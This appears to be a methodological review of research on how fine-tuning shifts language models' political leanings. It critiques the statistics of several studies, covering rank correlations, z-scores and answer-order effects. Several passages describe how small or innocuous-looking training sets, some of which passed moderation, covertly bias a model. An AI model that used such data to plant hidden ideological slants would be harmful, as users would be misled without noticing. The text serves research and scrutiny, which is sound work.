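Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built the instruction set for *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, a study of how much slanted training material it takes to shift a model. They started with 664 survey questions from Pew Research and had GPT-4 write similar ones, discarding any that overlapped too much with the rest. This produced 6,156 instructions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote two short replies to each, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, without naming the side. An American annotator read 180 of the replies and judged that 79% leaned the intended way and 13% were neutral.

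To measure a model's leaning, Chen and colleagues had it answer the instructions freely and had GPT-4 label every answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1). The score is the average label, or

S = share of right answers − share of left answers.

A model whose answers are 60% left, 30% neutral and 10% right scores −0.5. Before the researchers altered them, all four models leaned left overall, most strongly on gender, race and the economy. However, the prompt told them to write a response with "a distinct political ideology" and offered right, left and neutral as options, so their scores may differ from those they would get on ordinary users' questions.

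In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 pairs from a single topic. Both models moved in the intended direction, including on topics absent from the training material. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Just 100 left-leaning pairs about gender moved Llama-2-7B clearly to the left on the economy, race and immigration. A hundred right-leaning pairs moved it on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration. The models still shifted when the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted pairs into 52,000 ordinary training examples.

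GPT-4 both wrote the training replies and judged the results, so the models might have picked up phrases that GPT-4 treats as partisan without changing their positions. To address this, Chen and colleagues gave the altered models the Political Compass Test and used the test's own scoring. Left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic the training covered. The shift is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of GPT-4's judging.

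The two models are now several generations old, so the exact amounts of data needed to shift them shouldn't be applied to current models. Later work, *PReSS* (2025), suggests that a model's unstable stances are more likely than its stable ones to change under prompting or fine-tuning toward the opposite ideology.

How IdeoINST entered the Cyprus dataset is unclear. Paschalides and colleagues list 6,601 left-leaning and 4,442 right-leaning entries, but the original has one reply of each kind per instruction, so the two counts should be equal, and 6,601 is more than the number of instructions. Chen and colleagues released only the instructions and withheld the replies so that nobody could use them to bias a model. The Cyprus team must either have obtained the replies privately or generated new ones. They don't state in their paper when they trained on this material, but "existing datasets"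 in the first stage on the poster probably refers to it.

### Reading bills

The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, labels each bill with a policy area and a list of subjects. Paschalides and colleagues sampled 3,264 bills from a public collection of 119,265 labeled bills from the 108th to the 118th Congress. They sampled within each policy area to keep the mix representative.

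The example bill is the Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act, which is about informing women who seek an abortion of the pain that, according to its title, the unborn child experiences. Its policy area is Health, and its subjects include Abortion, Anesthetics and Women. The prompt asks the model to identify the policy area and the subjects based on its "understanding and political ideology", but ideology should not affect the answer. A progressive and a conservative who disagree completely about the bill should still both file it under Health, so a model that gets this wrong has misread the bill. The template also includes the policy area in the input, which means the model only has to work out the subjects.

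Since the correct labels are the same for every copy, this task can't make the copies differ politically. It may help them handle legal language, which would be useful in the co-sponsorship simulation. That simulation uses bills from the same collection but asks for a decision on each one, so it can reveal a leaning. Paschalides and colleagues report no experiment that leaves out one task at a time, so we can't tell how much the bill task, or any other, contributed to the final models.

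### Scoring a ranking

In the ranking task, the researchers train on 80% of the lists and keep 20% for assessment. They compare two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of statements, d is the difference between a statement's ranks in the two orders, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five statements, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, and the formula shrinks to

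ρ = 1 − Σd²/20.

The formula 1 − Σd²/20 is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. The ranks 1 to 5 have an average of 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If x and y are a statement's ranks in the two orders, the correlation is Σ(x − 3)(y − 3)/10. Since d = x − y, expanding the squares gives Σd² = 20 − 2Σ(x − 3)(y − 3). Solving for the last sum and dividing by 10 gives 1 − Σd²/20.

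Suppose a model puts the Left-Wing statement first, followed by Center, Progressive-Left, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. The table compares this ranking with the left-to-right order and its reverse.

| Statement | Model's rank | Left-to-right rank | d² | Right-to-left rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Left-Wing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Center | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
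| Right-Wing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Conservative-Right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 34 |

The correlation is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7 with the left-to-right order and 1 − 34/20 = −0.7 with the reverse. Reversing one of the two orders always flips the sign. Because the differences are squared, large displacements lower the score far more than small ones. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect list lowers the score by only 0.1, so mixing up the two nearly identical healthcare statements in the ObamaCare example has little effect. Swapping the first and last statements lowers it by 1.6.

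Anyone repeating the calculation has to convert the lists into ranks first, because the numbers on the poster are only labels for the statements. For ObamaCare, the Progressive-Left order is 4, 3, 1, 5, 2 and the Conservative-Right order is 2, 5, 1, 4, 3. Paschalides and colleagues correctly get −0.9. Putting the labels directly into the formula gives +0.5, which would turn strong disagreement into moderate agreement.

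### What the correlations compare

Paschalides and colleagues most likely compared each model's rankings with the reference orders in the dataset, although the paper describes the scores as agreement between the rankings of different models. Agreement between models would be perfect when a model is compared with itself and the same in both directions for any pair. Neither holds in the published grids. For the small model Phi-2 before fine-tuning, the Conservative-Right entry against itself is 0.32, and the Progressive-Left and Center pair scores 0.24 in one direction and −0.01 in the other.

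The reference orders also determine what counts as a good score. Applying the researchers' written sorting rule to their average contradiction scores gives a Left-Wing reference order of Left-Wing, Center, Progressive-Left, Right-Wing, Conservative-Right, the same as in the worked example. A model that reproduced this order exactly would have a correlation of 0.7 with the Progressive-Left order. (Sorting by plain contradiction scores would put the Progressive-Left statement second and raise the correlation to 0.9.) For a typical list, any fall below 0.7 takes the model further from the target, and a model that shuffled the statements at random would have a correlation of zero on average. Paschalides and colleagues, however, interpret a falling correlation between neighboring positions as a sharper distinction between them.

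### Why one list is not enough

Five statements can appear in 120 different orders. One matches a given reference order exactly, and four others differ from it by one swap of neighbors and score 0.9. A random order therefore scores 0.9 or higher with probability 5/120, or 0.042. This is a one-tailed probability, which counts only results in one direction (XYZ Homework, *Online Statistics Education*). A model could lean either way, so the test should also count strong disagreement, which doubles the probability to about 0.083. By the usual 5% standard, a single list is significant only if it matches or reverses the reference order exactly. The −0.9 that the poster labels "significant disagreement" does not meet this standard, and neither does the 0.7 from the worked example, which 14 of the 120 orders equal or exceed.

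Standard software can hide the problem. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library, warns that its p-value for Spearman's correlation is accurate only for samples above 500 observations, and suggests a permutation test for smaller ones. The observations here are the five statements, so collecting more lists does not increase the sample size.

Averaging over many lists solves this. For random orders of five statements, ρ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) = 0.5. The average over N independent lists has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. With 25 lists, an average beyond about ±0.2 would be significant. With 255 lists, a fifth of the 1,275, the threshold falls to about ±0.06. The true threshold is somewhat higher because the lists aren't fully independent, since many cover the same issue and some may share statements. Resampling whole issues at a time would give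 a better estimate of the error.

By this standard, the significance marks in the paper are hard to understand. In the grid for Phi-2, an average correlation of 0.01 has the highest mark, while one of 0.58 has none. Paschalides and colleagues don't explain how they combined the lists into one p-value, and they report no error bars. The averages are more informative than the marks. Even a significant average only rules out that the model ordered the statements at random.

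### Measuring an untouched model

The ranking task could measure a model's default position, but Paschalides and colleagues never use it that way. Whenever they test a model before fine-tuning, they name an ideology in the prompt. To measure the default, a researcher would ask the model to rank the statements without assigning it any ideology, present each list in several shuffled orders, and keep count of refusals. The next step would be to compare every answer with all five reference orders and average the results. Here is how the order from the worked example would score, using the reference orders that the written rule gives for the average contradiction scores:

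| Reference | Order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | PL, LW, C, RW, CR | 0.7 |
| Left-Wing | LW, C, PL, RW, CR | 1.0 |
| Center | C, LW, RW, CR, PL | 0.6 |
| Right-Wing | RW, C, CR, LW, PL | −0.3 |
| Conservative-Right | CR, RW, C, LW, PL | −0.7 |

Comparing a model's answers with all five orders distinguishes a centrist model from one that ranks at random. Random rankings would average about 0 against each order. A model that reproduced the Center order perfectly would score −0.1 against the Progressive-Left order and 0.1 against the Conservative-Right order, so comparisons with the two ends of the spectrum would not be enough to tell it from a random ranking. But it would score 0.6 against the Left-Wing order, 1 against the Center order and 0.5 against the Right-Wing order.

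Given the doubts about the sorting rule, it would be safer to also report the average rank of each position's statements, which requires the labels but no answer key. If Left-Wing statements had an average rank of 1.8 and Conservative-Right ones 4.3, the leaning would be plain. But a ranking is only relative, because the model has to put one statement first even if it would reject all five when asked about them one by one.

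### Telling a model that it has a strong ideology

Every task in the Cyprus study begins with the same general instruction, called the system prompt. It describes the model as an entity with "a strong and unwavering political ideology" and tells it to reflect only its own political views. The prompt doesn't name an ideology, but it requires a partisan answer even in the test condition that Paschalides and colleagues describe as free of explicit ideological references.

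On an untouched model, such a prompt could make a slight leaning look like a strong one. For example, a model that normally gives balanced answers 80% of the time, left-leaning ones 15% of the time and right-leaning ones 5% of the time would score −0.1 on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. If the prompt rules out balanced answers and the model keeps the same three-to-one ratio of left to right, it scores −0.5. The prompt might also change the direction of the leaning, because a model told to be an ideologue has to pick a kind, and its choice may have little to do with how it answers ordinary users. Running the same lists with and without the prompt, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with their assigned roles, would show whether the prompt has these effects.

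The instruction doesn't always work as intended. Paschalides and colleagues quote an answer from the Conservative-Right copy of Phi-2 to a question about greater social acceptance of transgender people. The answer was "somewhat bad for society" rather than "very bad", and included language about balance and treating everyone with respect.

The fine-tuned copies saw this system prompt in every training example, so it may have become a cue for partisan answers, and the copies might sound less partisan in a conversation without it. The researchers don't test this, although it matters for their concern that someone could spread a manipulated model without users noticing. The prompt also suits some positions better than others. Its full version forbids the model to compromise under any circumstances, which fits poorly with the Center copy, whose position the researchers define by its search for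 bipartisan solutions.

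## Experiments that train models toward a political position

Paschalides and colleagues trained five copies of each of three freely available models, one copy per political position. The models were Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, which have 2.7, 7.3 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All three were small when the study appeared and are now several generations old.

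The experiment had three conditions. With prompting only, an original model was prompted with the name of the ideology it should hold. With fine-tuning only, a trained copy was prompted that it had a strong political ideology, but the prompt didn't include the ideology's name. With both, the trained copy's prompt included the name. Every version ranked statements, filled in questionnaires and decided which bills to co-sponsor, all at temperature 0.

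The researchers conclude that fine-tuning greatly improves a model's ability to represent the five positions, while naming the ideology adds little. Their questionnaire results support this for the broad difference between left, center and right, but the evidence is weak for neighboring positions. In the co-sponsorship test, whether prompting alone did better than training depends on how one counts.

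### Rankings

A successful copy should agree with the reference order for its own position. These are Phi-2's average rank correlations with that order:

| Position | Prompted only | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Left-Wing | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Center | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Right-Wing | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Conservative-Right | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

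Training raised all five figures, from an average of 0.26 to 0.39. Mistral's Progressive-Left copy also improved, from 0.32 to 0.57. But some of the gain may come from practice, because the copies were trained on four fifths of the ranked lists, including any quirks in the answer key, and the original models were trained on none. Training a copy to rank statements on a nonpolitical subject would have shown how much practice alone raises the figures.

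Training worked poorly for the Center position. Phi-2's trained Center copy scored 0.27 with the Center order and 0.50 with a neighboring position's order. The published grid doesn't make clear which axis is the model and which is the reference, so a reader can't tell which way the copy leans. On one reading, it agrees with the Right-Wing order at 0.50 and the Left-Wing order at −0.14. On the other, it agrees with the Left-Wing order at 0.50 and the Right-Wing order at 0.01. On either reading, the Right-Wing copy also matches a neighboring position's order better than the Right-Wing order.

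Paschalides and colleagues are more positive about neighboring positions, but they count both rises and falls in correlation as progress, so no change could count as a failure. When the correlation between Phi-2's Progressive-Left and Left-Wing rankings falls, they report a clearer separation. When the correlation between Mistral's Right-Wing and Conservative-Right rankings rises from 0.33 to 0.56, they report a better grasp of overlapping positions. Mistral's Progressive-Left and Left-Wing rankings correlate at 0.70, which they call robust differentiation. The written sorting rule implies a target of about 0.7. Mistral's 0.70 is close to that target, while Phi-2's fall took it further away.

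The paper's main text and appendix also report different correlations. For Phi-2's Progressive-Left and Left-Wing pair, the correlation was 0.38 with prompting. After training, it rose to 0.45 according to the main text but fell to 0.32 according to the appendix. For the same pair in Llama-3, the main text reports a slight increase, while the appendix reports a drop from 0.77 to 0.51.

### Questionnaires

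The clearest effect of training appears on the Political Compass, whose economic axis runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Paschalides and colleagues compared positions using Tukey's test, which checks whether each pair of averages differs by more than the scatter in the scores would explain.

| Pair | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left and Center | −2.44 (p < 0.001) | −7.38 (p < 0.001) |
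| Progressive-Left and Left-Wing | −0.74 (p = 0.91) | −1.03 (p = 0.52) |
| Conservative-Right and Right-Wing | −0.44 (p = 0.70) | 1.88 (p = 0.17) |

Training tripled the distance between the Progressive-Left and Center copies, to more than a third of the whole axis, but added only about 0.3 points between the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing copies. The trained Left-Wing copies must therefore sit about 6.4 points to the left of the Center copies and only one point to the right of the Progressive-Left ones. The copies learned to answer from the intended side, but their test scores don't reliably distinguish the two left-wing positions from each other, or the two right-wing ones.

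The researchers describe the change from −0.44 to 1.88 as an improved distinction between the two right-wing positions, although it is not statistically significant. The change of sign is a bigger problem, because it means the two positions swapped order between conditions. Whichever way the researchers did the subtraction, the Right-Wing versions were further right than the Conservative-Right versions in one of the conditions. The sign also changed on another questionnaire, Political Coordinates, where the gap went from 4.9 with fine-tuning to −8.35 when the prompt also named the ideology.

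Political Coordinates also gives a much smaller estimate of the effect of training. On its scale of −100 to 100, the gap between the Progressive-Left and the Conservative-Right grew from 4.2 to 28.5. Rescaled to the length of the Political Compass, the larger gap is about 2.8 points, while the gap on the Compass between the Progressive-Left and the Center alone is 7.4 points. On the study's two ten-question quizzes, prompted models showed no significant differences between any positions, but training separated the broad camps.

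Paschalides and colleagues report p-values as small as 2.9 × 10⁻³³ for the trained copies. Three models give only three scores per position, far too few for such a small p-value, so the researchers presumably counted repeated runs as separate observations. Repeated runs are nearly identical at temperature 0, so counting them separately makes tiny p-values easy to obtain. These p-values are good evidence that these copies differ from one another, but not that training a fourth model would produce the same gaps. For the trained Progressive-Left and Left-Wing copies, the main text gives p = 0.52, while the appendix gives p = 0.97.

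### Co-sponsoring a thousand bills

For the last test, Paschalides and colleagues drew 1,000 bills at random from the Congresses of 2017 to 2024 and had each version decide whether to co-sponsor them. They then calculated an ideology score from the answers, as they had for politicians. The column headings repeat the range of scores for each position:

| Version | Progressive-Left (0–0.22) | Left-Wing (0.22–0.39) | Center (0.39–0.64) | Right-Wing (0.64–0.85) | Conservative-Right (0.85–1) |
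|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, prompted | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.461 | 0.739 | 0.868 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 0.238 | 0.361 | 0.465 | 0.781 | 0.883 |
| Phi-2, both | 0.206 | 0.329 | 0.464 | 0.790 | 0.882 |
| Mistral, prompted | 0.121 | 0.201 | 0.426 | 0.754 | 0.882 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.227 | 0.337 | 0.504 | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| Mistral, both | 0.155 | 0.275 | 0.479 | 0.790 | 0.878 |
| Llama-3, prompted | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.785 | 0.870 |
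| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.461 | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3, both | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.786 |

Every row has the five positions in the right order, which is the study's best result for the finer scale. The prompted models also had the right order, so this result doesn't favor training. Training brought the two ends of the spectrum closer together in all three models. In Llama-3, the distance between them shrank from 0.76 to 0.53, and the two left-wing positions ended up almost in the same place.

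To decide whether a score is realistic, the researchers convert it into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the model and the average politician of that position:

z = (model's score − politicians' average) / politicians' standard deviation

They count a z between −1 and 1 as a good match. The appendix gives Right-Wing politicians an average of 0.6905 and a standard deviation of 0.0854, so Mistral's fine-tuned score of 0.720 should have a z of 0.0295/0.0854, or about 0.35. The results table gives a z of 0.959. Both values count as a match, but elsewhere such discrepancies change whether a score counts as one.

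The z-scores must come from different groups of politicians than the ones in the appendix. One can calculate a group's average from any two scores and their z-scores. For the Conservative-Right this average is about 0.82, which is too low for a group whose range starts at 0.85. The researchers may have used GovTrack's own labels for the z-scores and their own clusters for the ranges.

Their verdicts don't follow the stated rule either. The results table marks z-scores of 1.318 and −1.415 as matches and 1.395 as a miss. The marks do fit a looser rule that the researchers don't mention, under which a model matches if it falls within roughly the middle 95% of the politicians in its group. The choice of rule decides which condition wins:

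| Rule for a match | Prompted only | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published z-score between −1 and 1 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Marks in the results table | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Score inside the position's own range | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| z-score recalculated from the appendix (no Conservative-Right figures) | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Paschalides and colleagues write that fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" prompting in this test, but only the marks in their results table support that. The two methods tie under the stated rule, and prompting does better under either of the other rules. Their first example of an improvement is Phi-2's Center copy, whose z went from 0.275 to 0.375, but a z further from zero means a worse match. The results table also gives different values for the same two versions, 0.320 and 0.430.

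A model could also take a shortcut on this test, because the prompt gives the party of each bill's sponsor along with the bill's title, text, policy area and subjects. The scoring method ignores what the bills say, so a model that signed every Republican bill and no Democratic one, without reading any, would score as right-wing. The researchers suspect that the party label explains why naming the ideology helped some copies on this test. Removing the label, or swapping it on half the bills, would show how much the result depends on the bills' content.

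The models also co-sponsor bills differently from politicians. In the appendix, the models score above the average politician in 34 of 36 cases on the pattern that mostly tracks activity. Phi-2's Center versions score 1.00, compared with 0.44 for real Center politicians. A model that agrees to co-sponsor most of what it reads could still get a realistic ideology score, but its record would not resemble that of anyone in Congress.

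### No starting point

Every version had a named ideology in its prompt, political training or both. Without a baseline that had neither, the study compares training with prompting but doesn't show how far either one moved a model. For example, Llama-3's Progressive-Left copy scored 0.263 on the bills, which would be a large shift left from a baseline of 0.5 but a slight shift right from a baseline of 0.2.

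Any fine-tuning can change how a model answers, for example by making it more willing to take sides. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original would therefore not show whether the political content caused the shift. To isolate that effect, researchers also need a copy trained on similar material without the political slant.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used both kinds of comparison to test whether narrow, respectable-looking training material can shift a model's positions on subjects it never mentions. Chen and colleagues had already found this effect with openly political examples.

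### Economics lessons and country music

Most of the experiments by Graham and colleagues use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They began with 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude, Anthropic's model, write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer recommends taxing consumption and warns that taxes on capital are inefficient. The left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are in dry academic prose and mention no parties or politicians. Every set of answers passed OpenAI's moderation check.

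The three copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the same questions in the same style, so any difference between them must come from the slant of the answers or from chance in training. The researchers also rewrote the economics answers in a chatty assistant's tone and made a separate set from 62 practical business questions. Another pair of sets covers musical taste. When the choice is between country and hip-hop, the answer is country "every time" in one set and hip-hop in the other.

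They then gave the copies open-ended questions in ten areas, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and had an unmodified GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on right-leaning or left-leaning economics moved the average rating 0.20 in the same direction as the training, and training on balanced economics moved it 0.05 to the right. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

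Because GPT-4.1 was rating models related to itself, the researchers had three other models rate the same answers. These agreed closely on which areas had moved and in which direction, but less on how far. Estimates of the shift caused by training on left-leaning economics ranged from 0.15 to 0.24. Training on question-and-answer pages published by think tanks also moved GPT-4.1 in the expected directions, by 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left, so the effect doesn't require model-written text.

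Training seems to have made the model more willing to give extreme answers in general, as well as shifting its political leaning. On prompts meant to draw out extreme left-wing views, the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original and 0.37 for the copy trained on left-leaning economics. On the corresponding right-wing prompts, the balanced copy and the right-leaning copy both scored 0.28, up from 0.09.

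### What the order of the options does

To avoid relying on a judge, Graham and colleagues also wrote 159 questions with two possible answers, one coded left and one coded right. In the original test, the right-coded answer always came first. The researchers later repeated the test with the order reversed and found that the order strongly affected the answers. The table gives the share of left-coded choices. Its last column gives the change from the original model in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

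| Training material | Right option first | Left option first | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 61% | 78% | 70% | |
| Right-leaning economics | 23% | 62% | 42% | −27 |
| Balanced economics | 61% | 58% | 59% | −10 |
| Left-leaning economics | 84% | 87% | 86% | +16 |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | 28% | 38% | 33% | −37 |
| Left-leaning economics, assistant tone | 82% | 83% | 83% | +13 |

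The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-coded answer 62% of the time when that answer came first. Training moved the model 38 points to the right when measured with the original answer order, but only 16 points with the order reversed. The average, 27 points, is the fairest single figure. It is still a large effect, since the confidence intervals for the original model (64% to 76%) and the right-trained model (37% to 48%) don't overlap.

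Training changed how much the order of the options affected the model's answers. Reversing the options flipped the original model's majority choice on 18% of the questions, the right-trained copy's on 40% and the left-trained copy's on 4%. A researcher who checked only the original model for order effects and tested the trained copies in a single order would have mistaken part of this change for ideology. Paschalides and colleagues report no order check for their rankings or questionnaires.

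### Compass coordinates and the balanced control

Graham and colleagues also gave several copies the Political Compass Test, with the answer options in both orders, and submitted the answers to the test's website for scoring. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Training material | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
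| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | +1.38 | −5.95 |
| Taste for country music | +3.38 | +6.10 |
| Taste for hip-hop, pop and indie | −9.63 | −8.82 |

Training GPT-4.1 on a hundred short answers about music moved it almost 12 points on the economic axis and 14 on the social one, further than any of the economics sets did. The answers contain no policy, but they do carry cultural signals, such as a recommendation of children's songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which the model seems to have associated with a whole political outlook. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the trained model's answers most closely matched the positions of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, whereas the original model's answers had most closely matched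 those of the Greens.

The most awkward result is that the balanced economics set moved the model 4.9 points to the right, more than the right-leaning set did (4.4 points). Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics is still to the right of GPT-4.1's usual answers. That is plausible, but the social coordinate also moved toward the middle, even though the training answers don't cover social issues. Another possibility is that even-handed training material makes a model choose milder answers. Milder answers would shift the score to the right for a model that starts near the far left corner of the compass.

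On the two-option questions, the right-leaning set had a much larger effect than the balanced one, as intended. But the anomaly seen on the compass appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model, and rated its open-ended answers. Balanced economics answers moved Gemma 0.060 to the right, while right-leaning ones moved it only 0.039. Without the balanced control, readers would have attributed the whole 0.039 to the slant of the answers.

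The size of a shift also depends heavily on the test used to measure it. The researchers asked the GPT-4.1 copies 1,506 survey questions from Pew Research and measured whether their answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The original model was slightly closer to Democrats, by 0.047 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training a taste for country music made the model closer to Republicans by 0.058. These shifts are in the same directions as on the compass, but a model that crosses most of the compass moves only about a tenth of a point on this scale.

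### When a shift has no direction

Training can also change political answers without moving them left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, on about 100 examples each that asked for a favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

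Both copies changed a great deal, and in similar ways. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often gave 0. Both also became more supportive of gun rights and abortion, a combination that doesn't fit either party. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes defended the rating and sometimes answered that it should have been 9.

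Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any, or that training made them less coherent. Either effect could also contribute to the shifts in the other experiments. If Terry had trained only the coastal copy, its new hostility to ICE could easily have been mistaken for the predicted move to the left. But the Southern copy changed in the same way, which rules out that explanation.

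### Why a movable leaning doesn't reveal the default

These experiments leave little doubt that a small amount of training can move a model's expressed positions a long way, even when the training material looks harmless. The size of the shift varies with the questionnaire, the order of the options and the tone of the training answers, so the experiments do not provide a general estimate of it. They also cover only ordinary fine-tuning of models that answer without an extended reasoning stage, while most leading models now have one.

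A fine-tuned model's score reflects both the original model's leaning and the effect of the training, and the score alone can't separate the two. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that studies relying on fine-tuned models leave out the biases of the unmodified models people actually use. Graham and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's default position on the Political Compass by testing the original model, and their training runs add nothing to that measurement.

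Graham and colleagues did not consistently find that a left-leaning model is easier to push left than right, so their results give limited support for inferring a model's default leaning from its resistance to training. Training on right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 further on the compass than training on left-leaning economics did (4.4 points against 1.6), but the left-trained copy had reached the end of the scale and could move no further. The right-leaning set also had the larger effect on the two-option questions, while the two sets had equal effects on the open-ended questions. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant examples, the leftward shift on the open-ended questions fell by half, to 0.10, and the rightward shift almost disappeared, at 0.02. They see this last result as a sign of GPT-4.1's original leftward leaning, though the compass scores alone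 could have suggested the opposite.

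## Whether a ranking shows what a model prefers or what it knows

A researcher can ask a language model to order five political statements by how much it agrees with each, which calls for a preference, or from left to right, which calls only for knowledge. A model that agrees most with the Progressive-Left statement and least with the Conservative-Right one may give the same list under either instruction.

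Assigning the model a side makes it even harder to tell preference from knowledge. A left-leaning model and a right-leaning one, both told to answer as a Conservative-Right politician, can produce the same right-to-left list from knowledge alone. O'Hagan and Schein asked models to write the policies that a lawmaker at a given point on the scale, such as +3, might support. Across 18 issues, a second model's scores for these texts were largely consistent with the positions requested. Because a model can't prefer all of these positions, its ability to write for them doesn't show which one it prefers.

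Paschalides and colleagues define their ranking task as ordering statements by "their level of alignment with a given ideology", which tests knowledge. When the prompt names the ideology, a high score shows that the model knows the spectrum and follows instructions. The fine-tuned copies had to supply the direction of the ranking without being given an ideology's name, but they had already trained on lists that ran in that direction. Paschalides and colleagues ask in the title of their published paper whether models adopt beliefs or only mimic them. A ranking can't settle this, because a model that held the beliefs would produce the same list as one that mimicked them well.

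A low score, such as Phi-2's in the Progressive-Left role before training, is ambiguous too. The model may have failed to identify each statement's political leaning, or it may have followed the role badly. The statements may also not differ as their labels imply. Asking Phi-2 to sort the same lists from left to right, with no role, would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had sorted them just as badly, its low score in the role would be weak evidence that it had followed the role badly.

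### Ordering parties and placing them

Ranking items correctly doesn't require knowing how far apart they are. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak tested the two abilities separately, using the four largest parties in Japan and the four largest in South Korea on ten issues, including welfare, the military and environmental protection. They based the answer key on the Manifesto Project's figures for the share of each party's manifesto devoted to each issue. An issue counted as "not a stated priority" below 1%, minor emphasis from 1% to 5%, moderate emphasis up to 10%, and major emphasis above that.

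Of the 100 questions, 80 asked for one party's level on an issue, and 20 asked which of a country's parties emphasized an issue most and which emphasized it least. The seven models included Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each question was a separate conversation, so a model had no access to its earlier answers.

Attia and Chudziak left one issue, "Economic Goals", out of the main results. The Manifesto Project uses this category only for economic statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic program scores low on it. The models relied on the category's name and confidently labeled it a core priority for such parties.

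| Task | Models' accuracy | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column gives the score of a program that ignores the question and always gives the same reply. Models were far better than such a program at ordering and worse at placing. For example, answering "not a stated priority" every time would have placed parties more accurately than the models did. The two results near 58% mean opposite things, because one is well above its baseline and the other well below. (For the least-emphasis question, a random guess does better than a constant answer, at 35.3%, because several parties often tie for last place. The models beat that too.)

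The models mostly erred by placing parties too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, when the true figure was 33.7%. If a model rates every party too high by a similar amount, the order of the parties stays the same. Attia and Chudziak checked this by ranking the parties by their assigned levels. Although only 24.3% of the underlying placements were right, in the 36 cases where the levels singled out one party, it was the correct one 52.8% of the time. When they asked the models for the comparison directly, the figure was 60.0%.

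Some of the low accuracy reflects caution. Claude Sonnet declined to answer 54% of the placement questions, and the seven models together declined about 14%. Excluding the declined questions raises overall accuracy only to about 26%.

When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels into the prompt, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%. The models therefore understood the question and could use the four levels, which suggests that they had lacked the facts. But because the prompt contained the answers, this tested little more than whether the models could read them. The researchers acknowledge that the models might still have had a rough idea of each party's emphasis that they couldn't translate into four levels.

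The study measures emphasis, not stance. Two parties can each devote 8% of their manifestos to military issues and take opposite positions on them, so the results don't show that models can distinguish left from right in Japan or South Korea, let alone which side the models favor.

The weak placements are compatible with the high correlation that O'Hagan and Schein found between GPT-3.5's numeric scores for US senators and NOMINATE, because adding the same error to every score doesn't change a correlation. If three senators belong at −6, 0 and 6 and a model puts them at −2, 4 and 10, the correlation is perfect although every score is four points too high.

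### Building a scale from pairs

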